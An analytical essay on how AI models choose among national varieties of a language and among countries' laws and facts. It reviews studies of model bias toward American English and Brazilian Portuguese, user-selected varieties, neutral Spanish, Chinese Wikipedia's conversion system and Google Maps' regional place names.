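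The linguist Christian Mair argues in *More uniformity and more diversity at the same time* (2024) that language models are entrenching North American standards worldwide, even at the expense of British English, and that smaller standards will probably fare worse. Mair also sees an odd exception: models provide favourable conditions for some non-standard varieties that are prominent in entertainment, such as Jamaican Creole.

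The loop is a stronger objection to some products than to others. Someone who asks a chatbot how volcanoes work reads the answer and moves on. Autocomplete puts the default into the user's own emails and essays, where other people read it as the user's writing. It also usually has no place to type an instruction, so the user can only reject one suggestion after another.

### Where the default holds

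These arguments support serving the largest centre when an error does little harm and people from other centres can easily understand the reply and correct it. The conditions apply to each request separately, so an assistant may meet them in one reply but not the next. The examples below assume a Portuguese message with no sign of the user's country and a model that defaults to Brazil's standard.

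| Request | Cost of a mismatch | Understood elsewhere? | Easy to correct? | Serve Brazil? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain photosynthesis | Some unfamiliar spellings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give a cake recipe | Perhaps an unfamiliar ingredient name | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Write a job application | A poor impression on the employer | Yes | Only before it is sent | Only if the user will check it |
| Complete emails as the user types | Small each time, but it accumulates | Yes | One suggestion at a time | Only until the text shows another variety |
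| Give the ambulance number | Possibly a life | Yes, which doesn't help | Perhaps too late | No |

Readers also have to notice a wrong default before they can correct it. A reader in Lisbon who sees *ônibus* knows at once that the reply is in Brazilian Portuguese and can ask for European Portuguese. But if the reply gives a Brazilian tax deadline, a reader who doesn't already know the Portuguese one has no reason to question it.

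## Does it work to let the user choose a variety?

A user in Lisbon who keeps getting Brazilian Portuguese can ask for the European standard, and the best recent models then use it almost always. Asking works less well with weaker models and for smaller national varieties, and it doesn't help users who never ask.

### Ways to choose

Software usually records the choice as a language tag, such as pt-PT or pt-BR. Phones keep a list of preferred tags in their settings, and browsers send a similar list to the websites they open. A tag affects a language model only if the product passes it on, for example by adding "Reply in European Portuguese" to the system prompt. A language menu in the product's own settings may do this, or it may change only the language of the buttons.

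Translation services present the choice of variety more directly, because they have to produce text in one. DeepL, for instance, offers British and American English as separate target languages but has a single English option for the source text.

A written instruction is the most flexible method. The user can name a variety that no menu lists and can change the instruction for a single message.

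### One stored text, several readers

Chinese Wikipedia lets readers choose which variety of written Chinese they see. In its early years it was nearly two encyclopedias, one in simplified and one in traditional characters, and many subjects had two uncoordinated articles. Since the winter of 2004–05, the site has kept a single text of each article and converted it to the variety the reader chooses.

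Readers can choose to convert only the script, or pick one of six regional settings that also change vocabulary. An article about pineapples shows 菠萝 to a reader who has chosen mainland China, 菠蘿 for Hong Kong or Macau, 鳳梨 for Taiwan and 黄梨 for Singapore or Malaysia. The software looks words up in site-wide tables, which administrators maintain. Where the tables produce a wrong conversion, editors can add rules for one article or mark up a single phrase.

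They need these exceptions because the standards don't match one to one. Simplified Chinese writes both "empress" and "behind" as 后, while traditional Chinese uses 后 for the first and 後 for the second, so software converting to traditional has to determine which word the writer meant. The same problem arises in English. Ananian, in *Ideas/A Dozen Visions for Wikitext/Native Script Editing*, shows how the markup could display "elevator" to Americans and "lift" to British readers. But in "Please lift those boxes and place them in the lift", an editor has to keep the verb from being changed to "elevator". Ananian adds that the markup is cumbersome and that the system cannot record which variety a text was written in.

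Substitution also can't cope with large differences in grammar, which is one reason Cantonese and several other varieties of Chinese have their own Wikipedias.

Letting the user choose a variety doesn't resolve differences in content. If an article gives 120 as the number for an ambulance, which is right in mainland China, a reader in Taipei will see the same number in traditional characters, although Taiwan uses 119. The familiar script may even make the mistake harder to notice. Editors from the mainland, Taiwan and Hong Kong have also fought over articles on Taiwan's political status and the Hong Kong protests of 2019–20, and a conversion table can't turn one side's account into the other's.

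An assistant could run a similar converter on its finished replies. The converter would reliably change *color* to *colour*, but it would need context to decide whether to change *lift*, and it would not correct a tax deadline from the wrong country.

### British English on request

A language model can instead write in the chosen variety from the start. Nayeem and Rafiei tested this by putting their 600 questions to ten models twice, changing only the requested language from "English" to "British English (en-GB)". The table shows the share of replies that their classifier, DiAlign, labelled American.

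| Model | Formal questions: English → British English | Informal questions: English → British English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% → 45% | 77% → 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% → 42% | 73% → 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% → 47% | 69% → 30% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74% → 70% | 73% → 67% |

The seven larger models all shifted by at least 24 percentage points on formal questions and 30 on informal ones. The three smallest shifted by no more than 8 on either. One of these, StableLM, averaged between 74 and 97 words when told to write exactly 50, so it may be bad at following instructions in general.

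Some of the 45% of formal answers in which GPT-4o seemed to ignore the request may be classifier errors. If DiAlign makes errors at the same rate as on news articles, it would label about 10% of answers as not British even for a model that always wrote British English, and GPT-4o's true share would be about 41%. Classifier error of this size therefore explains only about 4 of the 45 percentage points.

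The error rate on chatbot replies could be much higher, though. *DiaLLM* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on examples of sentiment and sarcasm did badly on unfamiliar text, labelling more than 80% of model-written British English as Australian. The researchers used human and model judges for British English instead. That classifier and its classes differ from DiAlign's, so its error rate is not a precise guide to DiAlign's.

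Having British people answer the same questions would show how many of their answers DiAlign labels American. Without that check, the 34-point fall is better evidence than the 45% still labelled American, because the questions and the classifier were the same in both conditions. Some of those remaining labels may be correct, since, as Nayeem and Rafiei point out, a reply can contain *colour* and otherwise follow American phrasing.

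The commercial models in this test are also out of date, so its figures are a poor guide to what a user gets today.

### European Portuguese on request

In a newer study of Portuguese, Ferreira and colleagues tested 20 models on 74 everyday conversations of two to six turns, written so that the user's messages fitted both the Brazilian and European standards. Without an instruction, most models leaned towards Brazilian Portuguese. In two further rounds, the first message asked for one of the standards. Gemini 3 Flash scored each reply from 0 for fully Brazilian to 100 for fully European.

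| Model | Asked for Brazilian | Asked for European |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 99.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 33 |
| AMALIA-9B | 35 | 96 |

The top score may be biased because Gemini scored its own replies. But a separate classifier gave the same replies 99.3. On a sample of 200 replies, Gemini's scores agreed with those of two linguists more closely than the linguists' scores agreed with each other (0.81 against 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement).

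Models have improved quickly. The score for European Portuguese rose from 33 with Qwen3-8B to 86 with Qwen3.5-9B, a model of similar size one generation later. In March, the *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) used the same conversations and found that only three of the model families it tested wrote European Portuguese consistently on request. By June, Ferreira and colleagues had tested a wider selection, in which several more families did so.

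AMALIA, a model trained for Portugal, has the opposite problem: it kept many European features when asked for Brazilian Portuguese. Sabiá-4, a model specialised for Brazil, scored 87 when asked for European Portuguese, so specialisation doesn't always cause this problem.

Weaker models also tended to drift back towards Brazilian Portuguese over the first three turns. Linguists who read a sample of replies found Brazilian grammar mixed with some European vocabulary, and Brazilian words such as *geladeira* ("fridge") where Portugal uses *frigorífico*. A product setting that repeats the instruction at every turn might prevent this, but the experiment gave the instruction only once.

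### Smaller centres

A user's choice is easy to follow when it is British English or European Portuguese, since both have long-established standards and plenty of published text. A user who asks for a less prominent variety can get a better-known one instead. *DialectLLM* (2026) asked models to adapt conversations to several national varieties of English. For Australia, a model changed "eggplant" to "aubergine", the British word, although Australians say "eggplant". Models also often used British spellings for Philippine English, which follows American ones. They seem to treat "not American" as "British", which is a new way for a dominant country's norms to replace another country's.

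*Digital Linguistic Bias in Spanish* (Kawasaki, 2026) examines whether models can recognise the words each country uses. The study covers 934 concepts in 21 countries, counting Puerto Rico as one. Its answer key is VARILEX, a database in which local linguists marked the predominant words for each concept. For "car", VARILEX lists only *coche* in Spain, but *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche* in Argentina.

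Each question named a country, described a concept and listed the possible words in random order. The model had to choose all the words that someone there would typically use. Three OpenAI models each received 17,911 of these questions. Kawasaki scored the answers by their overlap with the key, corrected for luck:

> overlap = words in both lists ÷ words in either list
>
> score = (overlap − overlap expected by chance) ÷ (1 − overlap expected by chance)

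VARILEX lists six words for a car. Suppose a model chooses *auto* and *coche* for Argentina. The model's list and the Argentine list together contain three words, two of which are in both, so the overlap is 0.67. Choosing two of the six words at random would give an overlap of about 0.25, so the score is (0.67 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 0.56. If the model chooses *auto* and *carro*, the overlap is one word in four, which is no better than chance, so the score is 0.

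GPT-5.1 did best with an average of 0.34, just ahead of GPT-5.2. Choosing the first three words every time would have scored 0.11.

| Region | GPT-5.1's score |
|---|---|
| Spain | 0.51 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 0.41 |
| Argentina, Uruguay and Paraguay | 0.39 |
| Mexico and most of Central America | 0.33 |
| Cuba, Dominican Republic and Puerto Rico | 0.32 |
| Colombia, Ecuador, Peru and Bolivia | 0.32 |
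| Costa Rica, Panama and Venezuela | 0.31 |
| Chile | 0.14 |

Kawasaki also asked yes-or-no questions about single words. GPT-4o again did best for Spain and worst for Chile, measured by how far it beat the strategy of always answering yes.

Kawasaki found no evidence that models do better on countries with more text online. The rank correlation between a country's estimated amount of text and GPT-5.1's score was −0.31, which with 21 countries is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chile came last despite having some of the most text, and Equatorial Guinea came third despite having the least, probably because its vocabulary is close to Spain's. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues had earlier found an almost perfect correlation between text and performance across Spanish-speaking regions, but they used only 30 questions.

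Chile's low score may partly reflect mistakes in the answer key. For a car, the key accepts only *carro* and *coche* in Chile, so Kawasaki counts GPT-5.1's answer of *máquina*, *auto* and *automóvil* as entirely wrong, even though *auto* is the everyday Chilean word. This is only one doubtful entry, but Chile's score is so far below all the rest that the other entries are worth checking. Leaving Chile out would still not produce a positive correlation between score and the amount of text, though that amount is estimated from a public collection of web text because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data.

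Selecting Colombian or Panamanian Spanish will therefore probably help a user less than selecting Spain's. The test covers only recognition, and a model that recognises a local word may still not use it in a reply.

### Naming the country for facts

A model may also have learned a local fact but not use it when the prompt doesn't mention the country. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

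They measured this gap with questions about names, cities and customs, each with an American answer and a local one. They asked each question in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali without naming a country, and in English after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Naming the country usually raised the share of local answers by more than 10 percentage points. The average gap was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B. For Turkey, Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer 91% of the time when the country was named and 56% when it wasn't, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

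Part of the gap may come from switching from the local language to English, which most models handle better, rather than from naming the country. The largest gap, 68 points, was for Bengali. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates the two effects across 13 locales and about 80 models by comparing questions on local culture with questions that have the same answer everywhere.

In a made-up example, a model correctly answers 80% of general questions in English and 60% in Bengali, but 55% and 50% of questions about Bangladesh. Switching to Bengali lowers its score by 20 points on general questions but only 5 on local ones. Bengali therefore gives the model a 15-point advantage in reaching local knowledge, but its weaker Bengali hides this. The researchers found such an advantage in nearly all settings, using a more elaborate statistical model with similar logic. Users therefore shouldn't have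 to switch to English to get local facts. Naming the country in their own language is probably the better habit, at least with models that write the language well.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also repeated their 44 questions with the country named, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Some models still gave the American answer. American answers tended to make up a larger share of the mistakes in models that were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.49, or 0.64 among models that got more than 70% right).

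They take this as evidence that larger models won't outgrow the bias. The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it concerns the American share of mistakes, and the total number of mistakes is shrinking. A model with 40 mistakes per 100 questions, 10% of them American, makes four American mistakes. A model with 10 mistakes, 30% of them American, makes three. The better model has the higher share but gives the wrong country's answer less often. Still, a mistake made despite an explicit instruction is serious, since the user has already done everything the product requires.

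### The cost in variety

Naming a country can make creative writing more predictable. Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts, with and without the country named. Naming it made each model's stories more alike, and a model acting as judge rated them more stereotypical. Similarity rose only slightly, from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The study included no readers from the countries named.

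The researchers also tried applying the choice inside the model. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, which they averaged over many prompts:

> steering vector = (average numbers with the country named) − (average numbers without it)

They then added a multiple of this vector to the numbers at one layer of Gemma 2 9B as it wrote, without mentioning the country in the prompt. For Turkey, this raised the share of local answers from 56% to 70%, compared with 91% when the prompt named the country. But the Turkish stories were more varied than when the country was named, and the judge rated steered stories as less stereotypical. Accepting fewer local answers in return for this might make sense for fiction, but not for emergency numbers. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so a developer could build it into a setting, but a user couldn't do it in a chat.

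### People who don't choose

Even a perfectly obedient model helps only those who make a choice:

> remaining mismatches = mismatches under the default × (1 − share of affected users who choose × share of their replies that comply)

In the earlier example with invented rates of use, a Brazilian default gave the wrong standard to 12% of Portuguese-speaking users. If one in ten of those users chose their own standard and the model always complied, the figure would fall only to 10.8%. If half of them did and the model complied 90% of the time, it would fall to 6.6%. The best models are now close to full compliance for European Portuguese, so the number of people who choose matters more than further gains in compliance.

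There is little public evidence on how often people change an assistant's language settings, but there are reasons to expect that they rarely do. Someone whose phone is already in Portuguese may reasonably think they have already chosen a variety, and speakers of smaller varieties are used to adapting to the larger one.

Products can avoid some of this by reading the language tag already set on the device. The tag is better evidence of the user's variety when it differs from the factory setting. A user with en-GB or pt-PT probably picked it, or bought the phone in a country where it is standard, while en-US may only mean that the user never changed the setting.

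### Menus and the people they leave out

Menus also limit what people can choose. Nayeem and Rafiei note that ChatGPT and Claude both show "English (US)" as a primary English setting. DeepL offers two kinds of English, so a Nigerian or Indian user has to pick another country's standard. Chinese Wikipedia took years to add some regional settings. At first, its software gave Hong Kong readers Taiwan's conversions by default and Singaporean readers the mainland's. It added a setting for Macau in 2013 and one for Malaysia in 2018.

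The language of an interface doesn't show where the user lives, and a longer menu wouldn't change that. Many people use software in English in countries where English has no official role, and someone who moves from São Paulo to Porto has no reason to change their phone's language. If the product treats pt-BR as proof that the user lives in Brazil, this person will get Brazilian tax rules in Portugal.

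People may also need more than one variety on the same day. The Mexican student in Madrid might want Mexican Spanish for explanations and messages home, Spain's Spanish for a letter to a landlord, and answers based on Spanish law throughout. A single setting can't provide this. Two lasting settings, one for wording and one for the country whose rules apply, would cover most of these needs, and the student could ask for Spain's Spanish when requesting the letter.

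Language tags already allow part of this separation. In the Unicode Consortium's system, en-GB-u-rg-uszzzz means British English with American regional conventions, such as currency and units of measurement. It suits a Briton in Chicago who wants *colour* and temperatures in Fahrenheit. The tag does not cover tax law or emergency numbers, so an assistant would need a separate setting for those.

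## Can a default be neutral between centres?

Users who never change their settings still get replies in some variety of their language. A developer who doesn't want to favour Brazil or the United States may therefore look for a default that favours nobody. "Neutral" can mean several things. A levelled variety leaves out words and grammar that mark a particular country, without changing the facts in the reply. A general answer names no country ("call the emergency services"). A multi-centre answer gives the correct answer for each of several countries.

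### Neutral Spanish in films

Hollywood studios have long levelled the Spanish in their dubbed films, because they wanted to sell one soundtrack to some twenty countries. According to *El español neutro en el doblaje latino* (Martínez Moreno, 2022), early dubbed films such as *Pinocchio* (1940) mixed Argentine, Mexican, Cuban and other accents, and audiences rejected them. The studios then moved towards a single "neutral" Spanish, which was also cheaper than making several versions.

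When one researcher interviewed dubbing professionals, none gave a precise definition of neutral Spanish. An Argentine decree of 1988 describes it as "pure" speech that all Spanish speakers know and accept, which gives translators little guidance. Linguists have described it more precisely by listening to dubbed films. The table compares some of the features they found with informal usage in three countries.

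| Feature | Neutral dubbing | Mexico | Argentina | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You", to one friend | *tú* | same | *vos* | same |
| "You", to several friends | *ustedes* | same | same | mostly *vosotros* |
| Sound of *z* | like *s* | same | same | mostly like English *th* |
| "What happened to you?" | *¿Qué te pasó?* | same | same | often *¿Qué te ha pasado?* |
| Accent | central Mexican | same | different | different |

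Neutral dubbing shares all five features with the Spanish of Mexico, three with that of Argentina and one with that of Spain. By this count it is Mexican Spanish, and one linguist whom Martínez Moreno cites defines it as an exportable form of Mexican Spanish. Its vocabulary is less Mexican because translators avoid slang and local words, and a 1997 study found this vocabulary closest to educated usage in Madrid.

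Viewers in Spain don't accept the result as neutral. According to Marín Hernández's *El doblaje interlectal* (2024), the big studios usually make one version for Spain and a "neutral" one for all of Spanish-speaking America. Pixar made four versions (neutral, Mexican, Argentine and Castilian) of its films from *The Incredibles* (2004) to *WALL-E* (2008), then went back to two. Distributors have even redubbed Argentine productions into neutral Spanish for the rest of Latin America.

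### Neutral Spanish on a screen

The most Mexican feature of neutral Spanish is its accent, which written text doesn't have. Microsoft's *Spanish (Neutral) Style Guide* lists 20 Spanish locales in Windows, from Argentina to Venezuela. They format currency, dates, times and numbers differently but share the same text.

The Spanish words for "computer" show how much work neutral wording takes. The usual word is *ordenador* in Spain, *computadora* in most of Latin America and *computador* in Chile and Colombia. Microsoft avoids all three by writing *equipo* ("equipment") or *PC*. But *PC* is masculine in Spain and feminine in much of Latin America, so using an article with it would favour one side. Translators therefore write *tu PC* ("your PC"), because *tu* has no gender, and use *equipo* where the grammar would still reveal the gender of *PC*.

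Other choices are less even-handed. For "if you've already allowed", Microsoft recommends *si ya permitiste* over *si ya has permitido*. It describes this as the simpler wording, but it is also the tense that Latin Americans prefer. Most Office products address the user as *usted*, while Skype uses *tú*. *Usted* is more formal, but it is also more neutral because its verb forms are the same everywhere, while Argentines use *vos* instead of *tú*.

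Some objects have no name shared by all Spanish-speaking countries. A fridge is a *refrigerador* in Mexico and Chile, a *refrigeradora* in Peru, a *heladera* in Argentina, a *nevera* in Colombia and a *frigorífico* in Spain. These examples come from MultiLingual's *Shaping Latin American Spanish at Google*, which describes how Google writes for Latin America as a whole. Google's translators look for the most widely accepted forms, and chose *tú* because acceptance of *vos* varies so much between countries. When a text is prominent enough, they write versions for particular countries instead of a neutral one. For a Christmas promotion about skydiving with Santa, they used *salta* and *Santa* in Mexico, and *saltá* and *Papá Noel* in Argentina.

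### One notice in three versions

Suppose an office manager wants to write: "If you forgot your computer at the office, you can collect it until 3 April. Call Ana's mobile first."

- Spain: *Si habéis olvidado el ordenador en la oficina, podéis recogerlo hasta el 3/4. Llamad antes al móvil de Ana.*
- Mexico: *Si olvidaron la computadora en la oficina, pueden recogerla hasta el 3/4. Llamen antes al celular de Ana.*
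- Levelled: *Los equipos olvidados en la oficina se pueden recoger hasta el 3 de abril. Es necesario llamar antes al teléfono de Ana.*

Writing out the month makes the date neutral and loses nothing. A reader used to American dates could take 3/4 for 4 March, but nobody can misread *3 de abril*. Writing out the month also prevents misreading in English, although "3 April" still looks slightly foreign to an American and "April 3" to a Briton. Replacing "mobile" with "phone" loses very little.

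The word for "computer" can't be made neutral in this way, because Spanish has no specific word that every country uses. *Equipos* could equally mean projectors, so someone who left a projector behind may think the notice applies to them. Avoiding both *habéis* and *olvidaron* also makes the notice impersonal. It now reads roughly "Equipment forgotten at the office can be collected", which is fine on a noticeboard but cold in a message to colleagues.

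### International French and Modern Standard Arabic

The nominally levelled variety of French, called "international French" or "standard French", is supposed to serve educated speakers everywhere, but its pronunciation and vocabulary are largely those of formal speech in France. In Quebec the term recalls the European-sounding French that newsreaders and cultural programmes used until the 1970s. Whether or not that French aided comprehension abroad, Quebecers had to adapt to it much more than Parisians did.

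Modern Standard Arabic is a better candidate. People across the Arab world learn it at school, read it in newspapers and hear it on the news, but nobody grows up speaking it at home. An Egyptian and a Moroccan both have to switch from their everyday speech to use it, so neither is adopting the other's. Neutral dubbing Spanish is nobody's everyday speech either, but it is much closer to a Mexican viewer's speech than to an Argentine's.

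Even Modern Standard Arabic varies by country. January is *yanāyir* in Egypt, *kānūn al-thānī* in Syria and *jānfī* in Algeria, so a date is harder to make neutral in Arabic than in Spanish. United Nations documents usually print the Syrian and Egyptian names side by side. A reply in Modern Standard Arabic to a chatty question in Egyptian Arabic can also sound like a news bulletin, and people who had little schooling may struggle to read it.

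### Answers that name no country

A general answer can't give anyone the wrong country's rule. "Call the emergency services" is correct in Lisbon and São Paulo, but it doesn't help a person who asked for the number.

General wording can also suit only some countries, even when it names none. "Ask your GP" suits only places where the health system has general practitioners and people call them GPs, and "check with your state tax office" suits only federations. In "Call 911 or your local emergency number", only "your local emergency number" is neutral.

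Neutral answers work well when the differences between countries don't matter to the question. Someone who asks why a pay rise can't push all of their income into a higher tax band needs the principle, which is the same wherever bands exist. Legal questions are harder because a person about to act usually needs their own country's rule.

### Lists and their order

Listing several centres restores the useful fact but makes the reply longer. In the earlier example with invented rates of use, a reply that covers only Brazil suits 88% of Portuguese-speaking users. Adding Portugal raises this to 94%, Angola to 98% and Mozambique to 100%. Each new line takes as long to read as the last but helps fewer people.

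Someone also has to decide the order, and with it which countries to drop if the list is too long.

| Order | Four countries |
|---|---|
| By users in the example | Brazil, Portugal, Angola, Mozambique |
| By inhabitants | Brazil, Angola, Mozambique, Portugal |
| Alphabetical | Angola, Brazil, Mozambique, Portugal |

If the list has room for only two countries, just one of the three rules includes Portugal. All three rules are defensible, but a person in a hurry may well dial the first number they see. Models' own lists are less principled than any of these, since they often include the United States when the question is in a language that has nothing to do with it.

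Grouping countries by answer shortens many lists. Nearly every Spanish-speaking country sets the drinking age at 18, so one line plus an exception for Paraguay, where it is 20, covers almost everyone. A list also works only if readers know which line applies to them, which is easy for an emergency number but much harder for tax residence. Lists of alternative wordings soon become unreadable. An assistant can explain once that *ordenador* and *computadora* both mean "computer", but it can't print both in every sentence.

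### Wikipedia's rule for English

The English Wikipedia instead makes the procedure neutral and lets each article use one variety. Its style manual "prefers no major national variety of the language over any other". Editors should use words that all varieties share where such words exist, such as "glasses" rather than the British "spectacles" or the American "eyeglasses", and "ten million" rather than the Indian "one crore". An article with strong ties to an English-speaking country follows that country's usage, so the Great Fire of London gets British spelling and the American Civil War gets American spelling. All other articles keep the variety they already have, and if an article has none, the first editor to use a recognisable variety determines which one it uses.

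The rule has mostly kept editors from rewriting each other's spelling, but it doesn't produce equal amounts of each variety. American spellings still predominate in Nayeem and Rafiei's counts, presumably because many editors are American. A linguistic study of a 2010 copy also found more American usage overall, though British usage remained common in articles with British ties.

An assistant could borrow much of this. Shared words are a sensible first choice for any reader, and keeping the existing variety is a good rule for editing a user's document or continuing a conversation. The rule on national ties fits less well. An encyclopedia follows the subject because it has no particular reader, whereas an assistant's spelling should suit the person asking. The rule also can't settle a new conversation when the user's message has no regional markers. Wikipedia leaves that case to whoever writes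 first, which here is the assistant.

### The Gulf of Mexico on Google Maps

Google Maps combines matching the user's country with listing the alternatives. In February 2025 the United States government changed "Gulf of Mexico" to "Gulf of America" in its official register of place names. Google announced in *Gulf of America name change in the U.S.* that people in the United States would see the new name, people in Mexico the old one, and everyone else both. On a phone, the app determines the country from operating system information, including the SIM card, network and locale. On the web, it uses the region in the user's search settings or, if they haven't chosen one, the device's location.

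Mexico objected to the label Google shows American users. According to CBS News' *Mexico says it's suing Google for labeling Gulf of Mexico*, the foreign ministry argued that the new name should apply only to the part of the Gulf above the American continental shelf. President Claudia Sheinbaum announced in May 2025 that Mexico had sued Google. Duran (2025), in *Mexico Sues Google Over "Gulf of America" Label on US Maps*, quotes her as saying that there had been a preliminary ruling and that the government was waiting for further developments. News outlets do not appear to have reported a final judgment since.

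Google has continued the practice despite the lawsuit. In August 2026, during a trade dispute with Canada, President Trump ordered that Lake Ontario be renamed "Lake America". Desai and Wilson (2026), in *Google maps changes Lake Ontario to 'Lake America' for U.S. users*, report that Google Maps uses the same arrangement for the lake, showing the new name in the United States, the old one in Canada and both outside North America. El Universal's *Google Maps cambia nombre de "Lago Ontario" a "Lago América"* (2026) reports that Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, called the renaming "completely absurd" and that it has no international recognition.

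There seems to be a limit to what Google will rename on request. El Financiero's *Trump admite que le 'echó un fonazo' al CEO de Google* (2026) reports that, by Trump's account, he called to ask Google to rename the Atlantic "Ocean Trump", and Google declined because oceans span several countries. The Gulf and the lake also border more than one country, so this can't be the whole reason.

By using each country's official name, Google avoids ruling on which name is right, but only inside the countries concerned. Showing both names to a reader in France treats one government's new name as equal to the name everyone else uses. The order of the names also matters, and in February 2025 the label for other countries read "Gulf of Mexico (Gulf of America)". In Ammon's terms, the American name is valid for American officials because a higher authority backs it, but that doesn't make it legitimate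 elsewhere. Mexico goes further in its argument about the continental shelf, disputing how far that authority extends even on maps shown to Americans.

An assistant that lists rival centres by default must first decide what counts as a centre. If one government's order is enough, any government can add a name to everyone's map. If international acceptance is necessary, large and long-established centres have an advantage.

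### Is "neutral" just the dominant variety?

Many linguists would say that the search for a neutral variety is misguided. In *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of standard language ideology, the belief that some varieties are inherently better or more correct than others. They argue that no real community speaks the "standard", which is an abstraction that people define by contrast with the speech of less powerful groups. They also question whether a "view from nowhere" is possible. When a model writes standard American English to everyone, that variety comes to look like the normal form of English, and other varieties look like departures from it.

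Neutral dubbing and International French fit this argument well, since each took its pronunciation from one centre but has a name that mentions no centre. Models may make the same mistake, because they presumably treat the forms most common in their training text as unmarked. In Spanish, those forms may not be the dubbing industry's. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues point out that European Spanish made up half of the training text for MarIA, a family of Spanish models, and most of CEREAL, a Spanish text collection. A model told to "write neutral Spanish" might therefore produce something closer to the Spanish of Madrid than to that of Mexico City. The other studies of Spanish models described so far didn't test this.

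The evidence for the social effects is thinner. Smith and colleagues synthesise existing studies rather than running their own experiment. Their claim that a model's default makes users think less of other varieties rests partly on research in American classrooms and on people's general tendency to trust machines too much. Most of their examples also concern varieties such as African American English, whose speakers face open prejudice, a much more serious problem than an Australian faces when given American spelling.

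Smith and colleagues also consider the traditional defence of standards, that a common variety helps people understand one another, run an administration and get an education. They answer that these benefits have always been uneven, and that AI no longer needs a single norm because it can write to each person in their own variety. This is a good answer when the model knows who is reading. When it doesn't, it still has to choose some variety, and if it doesn't use a shared form, it will usually use another country's rather than the user's own. An Argentine who receives the levelled office notice finds it stiff, but it contains no words specific to Spain or Mexico.

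People also use shared forms outside the studios. Martínez Moreno quotes the remark that only characters in films and telenovelas speak neutral Spanish, but Llorente Pinto's *El español neutro existe* cites a broader definition by the linguist Violeta Demonte, who describes standard Spanish as a variety with no strongly local vocabulary or syntax. Speakers use it in writing, on formal occasions and with people from other countries. On this view, an assistant that avoids strongly local Spanish when it doesn't know the reader does what a careful Colombian does in an email to a stranger in Spain.

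Both sides can be right about different cases, depending on whose forms survive and who agreed to them. In 1931, consuls from several Latin American countries met in San Francisco to try to agree on the kind of Spanish to use in films. Google's translators settle key terms with colleagues in Mexico, Colombia, Peru, Argentina and Chile. A form that several centres have negotiated has a better claim to fairness than one that a studio or a training set happened to produce, even if the wording is much the same. A developer can check whose forms a model uses by repeating the dubbing comparison on its "neutral" replies. If one country matches on every row, the model is using that country's variety.

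## What changes when the centres set law, medical guidance or religious rulings?

Linguists developed the idea of pluricentricity for differences in wording, so its lessons may not apply to law, medicine or religion. For example, a reader in Lisbon would find a Brazilian word for a bus only unfamiliar, but a Brazilian tax deadline would be wrong for them.

### How other norms differ from language

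| | Language | Law | Medical guidance | Sunni schools of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What decides which centre applies? | Upbringing, schooling and preference | Place, residence or citizenship | Mostly the place of treatment | The school a person follows |
| Can a reader notice a mismatch? | Usually | Only by knowing the right rule | Only by knowing the right guideline | Only by knowing the school's ruling |
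| Do rival standards exclude each other? | Seldom | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Can two apply to one person? | Yes, harmlessly | Yes, and both may bind | Yes, if two doctors follow different guidelines | Seldom, though state law applies as well |

Users can't tell from a fluent answer that it applies the wrong rule. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a Canadian business magazine's report that accountants were correcting AI tax advice based on American rules. It also cites a guide to British employment disputes, which describes chatbots that use the wrong country's law and miss tribunal deadlines. These are anecdotes and don't show how common such errors are.

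Standards of a language also overlap and rarely forbid one another's forms. Someone in Vienna who writes *Januar* breaks no rule that matters outside a classroom. But two guidelines with different blood pressure thresholds conflict over whether a patient whose reading falls between them has high blood pressure. Some legal rules are easier to reconcile. For example, someone who faces two deadlines for the same form can meet both by filing before the earlier one.

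Some norms apply to everyone in a territory, while others apply to particular people wherever they live. The emergency number in Spain is 112 for everyone there, whatever their nationality. A Muslim who follows the Maliki school still follows it after moving from Rabat to Berlin. Tax law mixes the two principles. Britain taxes people who live there, while the United States also taxes its citizens abroad. An American in London who asks when the tax year ends therefore needs two answers: 5 April for Britain and 31 December for the United States. This person can mix British and American spelling without harm, but may face a penalty for filing only one of the two tax returns.

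Legal centres can also be nested. A worker in Austin is subject to federal, Texas and city rules at once, so an assistant may assume the right country and still give the wrong state's rule.

### Legal questions in English and Chinese

Wang and Suresh tested which country's institutions models assume when a prompt names none. They wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as tax, employment, healthcare, courts and data protection. A typical one is "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". They removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and a bilingual researcher wrote each prompt in English and Chinese.

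Four of the seven models came from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered every prompt under three conditions:

- with no system prompt from the researchers
- with a "helpful" system prompt, which told it to answer directly and concisely
- with a "single answer" system prompt, which told it to give only its single best response

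This produced 2,520 replies. A bilingual annotator, who didn't know which model had written which reply, labelled each one by the country whose system it mainly described. Replies that compared several countries without choosing one, and general replies, had separate labels. The table shows the combined percentages for all seven models.

| System prompt | Language | US | China | Another | Several | General |
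|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| None | Chinese | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Helpful | English | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
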